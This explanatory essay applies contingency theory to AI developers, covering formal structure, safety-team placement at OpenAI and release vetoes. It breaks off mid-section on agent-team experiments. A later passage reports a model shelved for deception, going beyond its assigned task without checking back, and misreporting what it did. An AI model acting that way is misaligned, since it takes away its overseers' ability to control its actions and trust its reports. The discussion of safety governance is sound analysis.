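# Contingency Theory of Organizations Applied to AI Developers and Regulators

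## Why no single structure suits every organization

Contingency theory holds that no single structure suits every organization, because the best one depends on circumstances, called contingencies, such as how fast the surroundings change, what technology the work uses and how large the organization is. By structure, theorists mean the rules, roles, reporting lines and decision rights that constrain what an organization's members do. Sociologists and management scholars developed the approach in Britain and the United States in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly from studies of manufacturing firms. It bears on how much frontier AI developers (the companies, also called AI labs, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) and the agencies that regulate them should rely on fixed rules and ranks, and how much they should leave to the judgment of whoever is closest to the problem.

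The early contingency theorists argued against the idea that there is "one best way" to organize. As firms grew at the start of the twentieth century, their managers had few large organizations to copy. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in a 1973 history of the field, lists the railroads, the military and the Catholic Church. The school of "scientific management", whose best-known figure was the engineer Frederick Taylor, offered general principles: centralize authority, draw clear lines of command, specialize, write policies down, and give each manager about six subordinates. Perrow grants that the advice worked. Its weakness was that it presumed a firm with the proper structure could run forever without much tampering. Markets grew more complex, products more varied and technology less settled, and by the late 1930s writers on industry were dropping some of the principles.

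For a while, the "human relations" school replaced earlier universal recipes with another, based on trust, delegation and autonomy. By the 1960s some of its members were recommending temporary teams and temporary authority for industry at large. Contingency theorists rejected this recipe too. They argue that structure should vary with particular conditions that an observer can name, and that an organization performs worse when its structure does not match those conditions. This is a stronger claim than "it depends", though the two are easy to confuse.

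### Burns and Stalker's electronics firms

*The Management of Innovation* (Burns and Stalker, 1961) drew the distinction that most later work starts from. Tom Burns, a sociologist at Edinburgh, and George Stalker, a psychologist, studied about twenty British firms, most of them in electronics, and interviewed some 300 people. According to Poggi's British Academy memoir, *Tom Burns* (2003), Stalker was a superb interviewer, but the book was entirely Burns's work.

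The setting was close to a natural experiment. After the Second World War, a policy of building up an electronics industry in Scotland and northern England led firms with settled products and habits to try to enter a trade where products and customers kept changing. *Dusty Books?* (Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, 2018) gives the example of attempts to turn makers of wooden railway ties into makers of computer components. Such firms found the move very hard, in large part because of how they were organized.

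Burns and Stalker described two systems of management. A mechanistic system runs on fixed roles, written duties and commands that pass down a hierarchy. An organic system runs on shifting tasks, sideways consultation and authority that follows expertise. They listed eleven features of each, and six of these carry most of the contrast:

| | Mechanistic | Organic |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Specialists each handle a separate piece | People keep redefining their tasks as they deal with one another |
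| Responsibility | Each role has precise duties, rights and methods | Nobody may pass a problem on as someone else's |
| Control | A hierarchy of superiors | A network, held together by a shared interest in the firm's survival and growth |
| Knowledge | The full picture exists only at the top | Relevant knowledge may sit anywhere, and authority gathers there |
| Communication | Mostly vertical: instructions and decisions | Mostly sideways: information and advice |
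| Loyalty | Obedience to superiors is a condition of membership | Commitment to the task and to technical progress counts for more |

A design engineer in the study described working in a mechanistic organization when conditions change. Designers handed their designs to production and regarded the matter as closed. Faults then turned up in features that nobody had thought important. By the time a salesman or production man reported a fault, the designer saw him as an annoying colleague who could not do his own job, and no longer saw the fault as a design problem. The division of duties that made everyone efficient on a familiar product also kept news of faults from the person who could fix them.

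Electronics made this worse because, as Poggi points out, a mechanistic structure rewards seniority, while the scientific knowledge a firm depended on often belonged to its younger employees. Such a structure also leaves top managers to watch the market and the technology, and in electronics they could not watch enough of either. A firm needed all its technically trained staff to keep up with new components, customers' changing demands and competitors' plans.

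Burns and Stalker acknowledged that the organic system also has drawbacks. Managers in organic firms were often anxious about what they should be doing and what others expected of them, and many wanted more clearly defined roles. The work demanded a commitment closer to a scientist's than to an ordinary employee's. Organic firms still had ranks, and senior people usually took the lead, but on the understanding that the lead belonged to whoever proved best informed. Shared beliefs about the firm's goals partly replaced the formal commands used in other firms.

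Mechanistic and organic management systems are the two ends of a scale, with intermediate stages between them. A firm that alternates between stability and upheaval may also alternate between the systems, and one firm can use both at once, which Burns and Stalker said happens frequently. They declined to rank one system above the other. Nothing in their experience suggested that a firm in stable conditions should give up a mechanistic system for an organic one, and they concluded that "there is no optimum type of management system".

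Mechanistic firms usually responded to change by adding to their existing structure. They created specialist posts to handle unfamiliar problems and gave the new specialists rank in the hierarchy. According to Hinings and colleagues, lines of authority then grew more tangled and ambiguous, while existing departments fought for control of the new functions and their funding. Firms also commonly set up committees, which let them discuss a new problem without changing any department or job description. Burns and Stalker regarded these distorted forms as pathologies of the mechanistic system. Firms intended them to increase flexibility, but each one added bureaucracy and made flexibility harder to achieve.

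Hinings and colleagues think that textbooks have misread the book as a catalogue of two structures, when most of it concerns the politics of change and why change fails. That reading seems right. The evidence comes from interviews and close observation, so it is good on how the trouble arose but weak on how much performance a firm lost by it. The sociologist Gordon Marshall judged the principal findings still robust after more than a quarter of a century of further research, though later quantitative tests have complicated that judgment. Marshall also points out that the main determinant of how a firm was managed was the code of conduct its chief executive imposed, which readers tend to miss because Burns introduced it only near the end. A firm in a changing market becomes organic only if somebody at the top reads the situation correctly and acts on it, and in many of these firms nobody did.

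### Woodward's hundred factories

Joan Woodward, a British industrial sociologist, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. The *Introduction* (2010) to a volume of essays in her honour records that her research unit, at a technical college in South East Essex, opened in 1953 with money that came ultimately from the Marshall Plan. Her team surveyed 100 manufacturing firms in South Essex to see whether the classical principles of management worked in practice. At first they found no clear pattern. The firms differed widely in structure, and following the principles was not associated with commercial success.

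A pattern appeared when Woodward sorted the firms by how they made things. Unit producers made single articles or small batches to a customer's order. Mass producers made standard goods in large numbers. Continuous-process producers, such as chemical plants, ran an unbroken flow of material through their equipment. The number of management levels and the ratio of managers to other staff both rose from unit to mass to continuous-process production. But unit and continuous-process firms both had small groups of skilled workers, while supervisors in mass production were in charge of large groups of less skilled workers. Overall, the mass producers were mechanistic and the other two types were organic.

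Woodward then compared the successful firms with others of the same production type. On these measures, the successful firms were close to the typical firm of their type, while the unsuccessful ones tended to deviate from it, some by having too much of a feature and others by having too little. This explains the earlier confusion. Successful mass producers looked much as the classical writers said a firm should, so the "one best way" was a fair description of that kind of factory. Successful unit producers were organized differently and would probably have done worse if they had tried to follow the classical model.

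A survey of one district in one decade cannot prove that structure caused the firms' success, since prosperous firms may have had the means to organize themselves as they liked. But Perrow reports that American researchers who studied hospitals, juvenile correctional institutions and industrial firms soon reached very similar conclusions. They found that bureaucracy worked best for routine operations and decentralized, temporary groups for nonroutine ones. Perrow adds that most work in 1973 was routine, a point enthusiasts for organic management tend to omit, so the defenders of bureaucracy perhaps had the stronger case.

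### Why uncertain work overloads a hierarchy

Burns and Stalker emphasized the rate of change, and Woodward emphasized production technology. Galbraith (1974), in *Organization Design*, offered an explanation of why both affect which structure works best, starting from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's work on cognitive limits. People have limited time, attention and information, so a manager can settle only so many questions in a week.

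This limit hardly matters when the work is predictable. The organization writes rules in advance for ordinary cases, and people coordinate by following them, without needing to talk. Galbraith calls a case that no rule covers an exception. It normally goes up to the lowest manager whose authority covers everyone it affects. A hierarchy handles exceptions well when they are rare, but uncertain work produces many of them, because the less people know about a task beforehand, the more they have to decide while doing it.

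A manager who settles exceptions for several teams can quickly fall behind when the work changes. Suppose a manager has eight teams and can settle ten exceptions a week. While the work is stable, each team meets one exception a week and the manager keeps up. If the product starts to change and each team meets three a week, 24 arrive and 14 go unanswered. After four weeks, 56 are waiting, and the teams that raised them have either stopped work or guessed at the answers.

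An organization can relieve the load by reducing the number of exceptions or by handling more of them. Slack reduces exceptions. For example, if the schedule has a spare week, a part that arrives two days late doesn't create one. Giving each team all the people and equipment its product needs also reduces them, because fewer questions cross team boundaries. To handle more exceptions, the organization can invest in better systems for carrying information up to managers or create sideways links, from direct contact between two engineers to joint task forces and permanent teams, so that people settle matters at the level where they arise. If the eight teams settle 15 of their 24 exceptions among themselves, nine reach the manager and no queue forms.

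Slack requires extra money or time, and sideways links take up the working hours of the people who maintain them. A firm with few exceptions would gain nothing from either, which is why the mechanistic form is still the better choice in stable conditions. The same reasoning explains the distorted forms. A new specialist post in a mechanistic firm adds another person for questions to pass through, and it doesn't reduce the load on top managers unless the specialist can settle something that previously had to go to them.

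Daft and Lengel (1986) qualified Galbraith's account, which treats the difficulty as missing information that more data can supply. Sometimes people have plenty of data but disagree about what it means or which question to ask. Daft and Lengel call this equivocality, and a faster reporting system does little to resolve it. People have to talk until they share an interpretation, so the type of link an organization builds matters as well as the number of links.

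### Putting a number on fit

Contingency theorists use the word fit for the match between an organization's structure and its contingencies, and misfit for the lack of one. A simple formula expresses the idea:

performance = maximum − b × |actual structure − suited structure|

The vertical bars mean the size of the gap, regardless of direction, and b is the performance lost per unit of gap.

An example with invented figures shows how the best structure can depend on an organization's surroundings. Formalization is the extent to which an organization writes down its roles and procedures and makes them binding. The example scores formalization and the rate of change in the organization's surroundings from 0 to 10, and assumes that the suited level of formalization is 10 minus the rate of change. Performance is 100 at the suited level and falls by 6 for each point of formalization above or below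 it. A firm with formalization of 7 in a fast-moving trade (change of 7, suited level 3) scores 100 − 6 × 4 = 76. An identical firm in a quiet trade (change of 2, suited level 8) scores 100 − 6 × 1 = 94. If both cut their formalization to 3, the first firm rises to 100 and the second falls to 70. No single level of formalization, whether strict or loose, is best for both firms.

Writing the claim out like this answers a serious complaint made in 1981 by the organizational scholar Claudia Bird Schoonhoven, who objected that contingency theorists had left "fit" too vague to test. They wrote that a structure was "appropriate to" or "consistent with" an environment without stating the mathematical relationship they had in mind, and different relationships lead to different predictions. A defender of the theory can then always wait to see how a firm does and call it a misfit if it fails or a fit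 if it thrives.

A stated formula removes much of the room for that escape. It names the variables, and it implies that too much structure lowers performance exactly as much as too little, an assumption that a critic can check and replace with two separate values of b. Data can also count against the formula, because if researchers measure many firms and find that b is zero, fit in this sense makes no difference to performance. The formula does not supply the suited level of structure, so researchers have to fix that level beforehand, from theory or from a different set of firms. If they infer it from the successful firms, their finding that successful firms have good fit is circular. Woodward's result is open to a mild version of this objection, since it compares the firms in each class with the typical firm of that class in the same sample.

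Nobody has yet estimated b or the suited level for AI organizations, and no study appears to test contingency theory directly on a frontier AI developer or an AI regulator. Recent work that brings organization theory to AI has mostly had other aims. In *Harder than the Task*, for example, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) use the theory to classify the organizational conditions that AI agents face at work, and find that fewer than a quarter of 522 prominent AI benchmarks claim to cover any of them. They examine the work that AI systems do, not how the companies building those systems should organize themselves. Applying contingency theory to AI developers and regulators therefore means inferring from electronics firms, factories, hospitals and other industries, and each inference depends on how strong the case is that the AI organization resembles them in the contingency at issue.

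## How much formal structure an AI developer needs

The simplest prediction from Burns and Stalker's work is that AI developers should be organic, because their technology changes quickly. Accounts from staff suggest that parts of OpenAI and Anthropic work this way. But research on start-ups mostly supports having more structure than the prediction implies, and a 2009 simulation suggests that rapid change alone is no reason to have less structure.

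### Working at OpenAI and Anthropic

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI after about 14 months, published his reflections on the company in July 2025. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) reproduces several passages. OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people during his time there, and after a year he was in the top 30% by length of service. Engineers kept their code in one giant repository, which held both libraries by Google veterans and throwaway notebooks by new PhDs, and nobody enforced a company-wide style guide. NDTV's *Pretty Workable* quotes his description of OpenAI as "incredibly bottoms-up, especially in research". Projects started spontaneously, moved fast and sometimes collided.

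That is close to the organic pattern, but French-Owen also described its strains. In a passage quoted in Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution*, he wrote that everything breaks when a company grows so quickly, including reporting structures, hiring and the way it ships products. He also described differences within OpenAI. Some teams sprinted all the time while others watched over large training runs, and research, product and sales worked to very different time horizons.

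*Running an AI-native engineering org* (Fung, 2026) describes the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software with AI agents. When Fiona Fung joined as a manager, the team wrote a six-month roadmap that was out of date by month three. The team now plans "just in time". People build a prototype, give it to colleagues to use and act on the feedback, with few formal product reviews. Product managers write code, and engineers take on design. New managers start as ordinary engineers, and staff move to wherever the work is.

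The team does have a few mandatory rules. Everyone must use the product, the team must stay as flat as possible, and members must question old processes and drop those that no longer work. Within those rules, small sub-teams decide how to plan and how to sort incoming problems. Claude checks code for style and bugs, but Fung still wants human experts to review legal risks and security-sensitive code.

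The team differs in one respect from Burns and Stalker's organic firm, which depended on colleagues consulting each other. Fung's engineers ask Claude about a piece of code before they look for its author. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* research on its own staff describes the same habit across a wider group, and some engineers in that research reported fewer chances for mentoring and collaboration. Consulting colleagues gave people information, which an AI system can often supply faster. It also helped them overcome what Daft and Lengel called equivocality, the difficulty of agreeing on what a problem is. It is less clear that separate conversations with Claude do this.

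These accounts are good evidence of how people worked, but they do little to show that it was the best way to work. French-Owen was one engineer in a company of thousands, and Fung was writing on the company's blog about a product it sells. Neither could compare the results with those of a similar but more formal team.

### Start-ups that did better with more structure

*Revisiting Burns and Stalker* (Sine, Mitsuhashi and Kirsch, 2006) tested the prediction on new Internet ventures between 1996 and 2001, a very turbulent market where it ought to hold. The study used three measures of structure: formalization of the founding team, specialization (how far members stuck to separate functions) and administrative intensity (how much of the organization was devoted to managing the rest). Ventures that scored higher on these measures outperformed the more organic ones.

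The explanation goes back to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who argued in 1965 that new organizations suffer from a "liability of newness". Their members have to invent their roles while learning them, often alongside strangers. Four founders who share every job, for example, have to work out who will call the customer before they can start selling, a step they can skip if one of them is solely responsible for sales.

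Hierarchy appears to help young firms too, though it can make their ideas less novel. *The myth of the flat start-up* (Lee, 2022) distinguishes creative success (novelty) from commercial success (profit). A flatter start-up can come up with better ideas, but without managers its employees may explore endlessly, fight over projects and leave. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why startups need hierarchical structure*, Lee found that the most successful firms that begin flat usually start adding levels of management at about 20 or 30 employees, a hundredth of OpenAI's size in 2025.

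This doesn't have to contradict Burns and Stalker. Their electronics firms were mostly established businesses with many ranks and written duties, whereas Internet ventures started with almost none. If performance first rises and then falls as a firm adds structure, the electronics firms would have done better with less of it and the Internet ventures with more.

A fast-growing AI developer may have too little formal structure even when its founders worry about having too much. This is an inference from Stinchcombe's reasons, which apply to people who don't yet know their roles or each other. OpenAI was nearly ten years old when French-Owen left, so it was not a start-up by age. But when a company triples its headcount in a year, at least two thirds of its staff at the end of that year are new, and many of them will be in that position.

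### Why speed alone does not call for less structure

*Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules* (Davis, Eisenhardt and Bingham, 2009) uses a simulation to find where the peak lies and what moves it. The paper defines structure as constraint on action. The simulated organization tries to capture opportunities, such as new products, and each opportunity is a string of ten 1s and 0s that stand for features to get right. A rule also has ten places. Some specify a 1 or a 0, and the organization improvises the rest by picking 1 or 0 at random. The number of specified places is the amount of structure.

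The paper's own example uses a rule with five specified places and five open ones:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0 | ? | 1 | ? | 1 | 0 | ? | ? | ? | 0 |
| Actions taken | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Match | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

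All five rule-based actions and two of the five improvised ones match, for a total of seven. Complexity, the number of matches needed, is six here, so the organization captures the opportunity and collects its payoff.

Improvising takes more attention than following a rule because people have to work out what to do. Checking a rule against an opportunity takes 1 unit of attention, each rule-based action takes another 1, and each improvised action takes 10. The attempt above takes 1 + 5 + 50 = 56 units. The organization has 2,800 units in each time step, enough for 50 such attempts. It has enough for 96 attempts if eight places are specified (29 units each), but only 30 if one is specified (92 units each).

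Davis and colleagues ran this simulation 50 times, for 200 time steps each, and averaged the total payoffs. Performance was highest when three of the ten places were specified, and it fell more steeply with fewer than three than with more. An organization with too much structure can pursue a narrower range of opportunities, but it saves attention and can make more attempts, whereas one with too little structure lacks the attention to use all its freedom.

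Davis and colleagues also sketch the curve with the formula ln(x)/x, where x is the amount of structure, ln(x) represents efficiency and 1/x represents flexibility. As structure increases, efficiency grows ever more slowly, while flexibility drops sharply at first and then levels off. The formula gives 0.37 at x = 3, near its peak. With seven steps more structure, at x = 10, it still gives 0.23, but with two steps less, at x = 1, it gives 0. The figures are only illustrative, since they picked these functions partly to reproduce the shape of the simulated curve. Still, the figures show the problem with a fit formula that applies the same penalty, b, to too much structure as to too little.

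The next step was to change one feature of the environment at a time and hold the others at moderate values:

| Condition | Meaning in the simulation | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | How fast new opportunities arrive | Performance rises; the best amount of structure stays the same |
| Complexity | How many places must match | Performance falls; the best amount stays the same |
| Ambiguity | The share of features the organization misperceives | The peak is lower and broader; the best amount stays the same |
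| Unpredictability | How little pattern the opportunities share | The best amount falls, and fewer structures come close to it |

Only unpredictability changed how much structure was best, because it changes how often the model's rules are right. In the low-unpredictability setting (0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1), one of the two digits turns up 80% of the time. The organization's rules contain the digits in the same proportions, so a rule-based action is right with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, compared with 50% for an improvised one. At the maximum setting, both digits are equally common, and a rule is no more accurate than a guess. A wrong rule also leads to the same wrong action at every attempt, while an improviser may get it right the next time.

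Saying that "AI changes fast" conflates these conditions. If new models arrive every few months, each larger than the last but built in a broadly similar way, that is velocity, which in the simulation is no reason to cut back on rules. A roadmap that goes stale by month three is better evidence of unpredictability, since the team couldn't foresee what it would be working on. A loose structure therefore looks reasonable for Fung's product team, but not necessarily for the rest of Anthropic.

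Davis and colleagues recommend that new firms add structure quickly in every environment, because a firm that starts with almost none is on the steep side of the curve. Established firms in unpredictable markets have a harder task because the range of good structures is narrow, so managers have to keep monitoring how much structure they have. They advise these firms to keep a few rules, especially for choosing which opportunities to pursue and when to drop them. Fung's short list of binding principles closely resembles this advice, including the permission to kill old processes, but the resemblance doesn't show that the team has the best amount of structure.

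A simulation can show that an argument is internally consistent, but not that real companies behave as the argument predicts. This simulation also models structure only as rules the organization has already learned, with no managers or departments.

Kessler, Nixon and Nord (2017), in *Examining Organic and Mechanistic Structures*, reviewed the empirical studies and found that researchers had measured the two forms inconsistently, which makes their findings hard to combine. Among the studies above, Sine and colleagues looked at roles and administration in founding teams, Lee looked at hierarchy, and Davis and colleagues counted specified actions. Fung's team would be organic on Lee's measure but between organic and mechanistic on a count of binding rules. Together, the studies support clear roles, enough managers to settle disputes and a few firm rules, but they don't show that a young developer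 needs long procedure manuals.

### Different structures for different tasks

Woodward sorted factories by how they made things, and the separate tasks inside an AI developer can be sorted the same way. In passages that Willison reproduces, French-Owen places the training of large models on a spectrum from "experimentation" to "engineering". Most ideas begin as small experiments, and those that look promising go into a bigger run. A big run is more like engineering a giant distributed system, with odd, unexpected failures.

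The comparison below is an inference from research on other industries. It also considers whether people can undo a mistake, which Woodward did not measure.

| Task | How routine it is | Whether a mistake can be undone | Structure that seems to suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory research | Not very; most outcomes are unknown | Usually, by dropping the experiment | Organic: small groups decide what to try |
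| A large training run | Planned steps, with unexpected faults | Partly; engineers can go back to a saved copy but lose time and computing power | Written checks before the start, then authority for whoever understands the fault |
| Serving a model to users | Routine for each request, not for breakdowns | Partly; engineers can withdraw an update but not the answers users have already acted on | Binding procedures for changes, with freedom for the person on duty to reverse them |

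Serving a model is probably more like running a chemical plant than like mass production, where the mechanistic form did best. Computers answer the requests, and people step in mainly when something goes wrong or needs changing. Woodward's continuous-process firms were organic, so steady output doesn't mean staff should work to a script. The reason for strict procedures is instead the damage one careless change can do when millions of people use the system.

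If this is right, an AI developer can be mechanistic in some of its work and organic in the rest, and trouble is likely to come when work passes from one system to the other. A researcher who can freely alter the training data for a small test model should probably need a second person's approval to make the same change in a run that uses thousands of chips. Someone has to decide how large a run must be before that rule applies.

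### Whether leaders choose their structure

The account so far treats a company's environment as given. The British organization scholar John Child objected in 1972 that leaders have a good deal of choice, so structure depends on what they want as well as on contingencies. They decide which markets to enter, they can tolerate some inefficiency while business is good, and they may prefer a structure because it protects their own position or matches their beliefs.

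AI developers fit this description well. Fung says the roadmap went out of date because of Claude Code, the team's own product. Each company's release schedule also helps set the pace its rivals have to match. An executive who says the market leaves no time for procedure is describing conditions that the company's decisions helped create.

Lex Donaldson, a persistent defender of contingency theory, replied that leaders can choose a structure, but a company whose structure doesn't fit its contingencies performs worse. Once results fall below what its managers will accept, they change the structure, and the company moves back towards fit. Leaders who choose a different market take on that market's contingencies.

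The reply is convincing over the long run, but firms correct a bad structure only when their results are poor, and other factors can keep results good. Donaldson himself recognised that a firm may stay in misfit while good times last. An AI developer with eager investors and fast-growing demand could keep a bad structure for years, so the fact that it uses a structure now is weak evidence that the structure suits it.

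### Commercial fit and safety

A more serious difficulty is that these studies don't count safety as part of success. Sine and colleagues measured ventures' business performance, Lee looked at novelty and profit, and the simulation totals the payoffs captured. In the simulation, a failed attempt wastes attention but does no other harm, and the opportunity usually remains available for another try. These results therefore don't rule out a developer that fits its market but is unsafe.

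A defender of the theory can answer that "performance" may stand for any outcome, including safety. Davis and colleagues argue that organizations that must minimize mistakes, such as nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, can use very extensive structure with little loss of performance. That argument is about predictable environments, where performance is almost the same across many levels of structure. In an unpredictable environment, the extra structure would reduce performance more, and an AI developer may have to choose between safety and other outcomes.

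Suppose a developer's best level of formalization is 3 out of 10 for commercial results and 7 for safety. In this invented example, each result scores 100 at its best level and loses 6 points for each step away from it. At 3, the company scores 100 commercially and 76 on safety. At 7 the scores swap, and at 5 both are 88. The theory can describe this trade-off, but it doesn't determine how much revenue a point of safety is worth.

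Donaldson's correction would also work unevenly here. When a structure loses customers, the losses appear in the accounts within months and managers respond. But a structure that lets a dangerous fault through may do no visible damage for years, and meanwhile the company seems to have found its fit. If the developer in the example responded only to its commercial results, it would drift towards 3.

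## How safety teams are separated from product work and tied back to it

A developer can counter that drift by assigning some staff to look for dangers and others to handle sales. Separating the two groups is meant to make them judge the same model differently, but it also makes it harder for them to agree. *Organization and Environment* (1967), by Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School, is the classic study of this problem.

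### Lawrence and Lorsch's ten firms

Lawrence and Lorsch compared six plastics firms, two packaged food makers, and two container makers. Plastics was the most uncertain industry, because products and processes kept changing and firms often waited a long time to learn whether an idea had worked. The container industry was the least uncertain, with packaged food in between, because container makers sold a standard product to customers who mainly wanted steady quality and prompt delivery.

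The study used questionnaires and interviews with managers to measure two properties of each firm, differentiation and integration. Differentiation is how much departments differ in goals, time horizons, working style and formality. A research manager in plastics might care about results years away, while a production manager cared about this week's costs. Working style meant whether managers put the task or good relations with colleagues first, and formality included the number of ranks and how often superiors reviewed performance. Integration is how well departments collaborate when they must act together. Managers rated it for each pair of departments on a seven-point scale.

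Differentiation helps each department deal with its own part of the firm's surroundings, but it makes integration harder because people with different goals and deadlines will disagree about the same proposal. The best plastics firms still scored high on both. The better food firm was also more differentiated and better integrated than its rival. The two container firms had similarly low differentiation, but the better one was more integrated. Lawrence and Lorsch judged success by changes in profits and sales and by the share of sales that came from new products.

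The successful plastics firms managed this with integrators, people whose whole job was to get research, sales and production to agree on decisions. The food firms relied more on individual product managers, and the container firms mostly needed only the ordinary hierarchy. In the best firms, the integrators' goals and time horizons fell between those of the departments they linked, and they and their colleagues argued out disagreements openly.

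Effective integrators had influence because colleagues thought they were knowledgeable. In weaker firms, people deferred to integrators because of their rank or closeness to top management. Knowledge probably worked better because an integrator who relies on rank can end an argument between a chemist and a salesman without knowing which of them is right.

The study covered only ten firms, with just two in each of two industries, and its measures relied heavily on managers' perceptions. When Henry Tosi, Ramon Aldag and Ronald Storey tested its uncertainty questionnaire in 1973, they found it unreliable and only weakly related to the actual volatility of firms' markets. The result is better treated as a well-supported idea about how departments work together than as a measured law.

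### Three places to put safety staff

Safety and product teams at an AI developer differ in much the same ways as research and production departments. A product team wants users and revenue, and it learns within days whether a feature is popular. A safety team looks for rare harms that may take years to appear, or may never appear because the team prevented them. It also needs fixed test procedures to compare one model with the next, while a product team may rewrite its plans every month. If Lawrence and Lorsch are right, a developer should preserve these differences and set up the links between the teams that they make necessary.

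It can do so in at least three ways. The comparison below is inferred from their work and the arguments about OpenAI that follow.

| Design | What information reaches it | What it can decide | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff embedded in product teams | Early, informal news of design changes and odd results | Details of one product; the product manager settles the rest | Staff adopt the team's goals and deadlines, and nobody sees risks that cross products |
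| A separate safety department | Its own test results, plus what product teams choose to report | Which tests to run and what to recommend | It learns of problems late, and others file its warnings without acting |
| A separate body that can stop a release | Reports and summaries that other people write | Whether the release goes ahead | It sees only what the reports contain, or leaders bypass it or replace its members |

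OpenAI has used parts of all three. Its Preparedness Team studied whether new models could help with catastrophic harms such as biological attacks, and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

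The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness Team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says it has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. In both accounts, senior specialists handle separate subjects.

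The Next Web makes a fair case for both central and embedded safety teams. A central team's warnings can be recorded without being acted on, and specialists who sit beside the engineers will probably hear of trouble sooner. But with the work divided by subject, there may be no single team with an overall view. In Lawrence and Lorsch's terms, the change makes integration easier by giving up some differentiation. Jain's office could still provide the overall view if it has the time and standing.

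Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a cross-functional Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. In a February statement, OpenAI (2025) said the committee also has authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

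These arrangements still appear to be in force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, refers readers to the 2025 rules for deployment decisions, although the company said in August that it would revise them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI, notes that the nonprofit overseeing the company kept control over safety and security decisions after the restructuring. The nonprofit therefore has the strongest power to stop a release, although it is the furthest from the test results.

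In the Lawfare article *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) pointed out that the chief executive controlled who sat on the advisory group, even though the board relied on that group for the information it needed to check the chief executive. Caputo proposed borrowing protections from bodies such as the US Federal Reserve. The board would ratify appointments, members would be protected from removal, and the work would have separate funding. He accepted that this would slow decisions. Under the 2025 framework, published six months later, leaders still appoint members for one-year terms.

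A real case for the rules came on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain cited the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope and at reporting what it had done.

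So a safety organization inside a research division can find a serious fault, and the company can give up a launch over it. That counts against the view that moving safety into research made it powerless. It is weak evidence about independence, though, because Caputo's protections are meant for disagreements between the safety staff and the chief executive, and nothing suggests that the chief executive wanted to release the model anyway.

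How freely people speak matters as well as the formal chart. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety and alignment employees whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the board committee and the advisory group. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the way the company handled the firings left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts as they used to. They are one side of a dispute, but if they are right about the fear, the advisory group will hear less from staff, whatever its rules allow.

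### Whether independence makes the information problem worse

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the division of labour keeps safety findings from decision-makers. Safety teams, product teams and leaders have different incentives and information, so a finding can get lost between them without anyone hiding it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this structural secrecy in her work on the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Structural secrecy helps a company gradually accept a risk as normal, because each release that ends without disaster makes the next one easier to approve.

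One proposed remedy is to make safety teams more independent. Safety staff would report through a structure insulated from release dates, and managers under pressure to ship could not overrule their decision to halt a deployment. This seems self-defeating, since it adds another division to an organization whose divisions caused the trouble. Lawrence and Lorsch would likewise expect a more separate safety team to need more integration, because it is more differentiated.

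A known danger stops a release only if someone with the power to stop it hears of the danger and then acts, so whether the remedy helps depends on which of these steps fails. Suppose, using invented figures, that embedded staff hear of 90% of serious problems but get a halt for only 30% of those, or 27% overall. A protected outside body might act on 80% of the problems it hears of. If it hears of 40%, it stops 32% overall, a small improvement. If separation means it hears of only 30%, it stops 24%, fewer than the embedded staff did, so a veto without access could do harm. With guaranteed access to test results and staff, the outside body might hear of 80% and stop 64%.

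The historical cases in Barkett and colleagues differ in whether the problem was a lack of independence or a lack of information. On the night before *Challenger* flew, engineers told managers that cold weather could cause the rocket seals to fail, and the managers overruled them. An independent power to halt the launch might have saved the crew. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the information existed but never reached the people who could have used it, so a veto would have made little difference. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator, so they were close to the information but not independent of the company.

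Barkett and colleagues do include some links between safety teams and product work. Managers would have to answer safety objections in writing, objectors could go outside the chain of command, and findings would go to people outside the company. These measures help once somebody has an objection, but they do less for a safety team that never learns that engineers changed the training data. The remedy would be stronger if the safety team had a right to see raw results and if some safety staff worked beside the engineers but answered to someone else for their pay and promotion.

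Barkett and colleagues do not directly test their diagnosis. They acknowledge that departures of safety researchers and revisions of safety policies fit their account, but also fit a company that is learning under difficult conditions.

### A safety lead in teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments similar to randomly assigning safety structures to companies, but with teams of AI agents. Nobody has done this with real AI companies. Each team had one manager agent, which split a programming job into eight parts and handed them out to eight coder agents. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. The experiments covered five Claude models, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and team structure.

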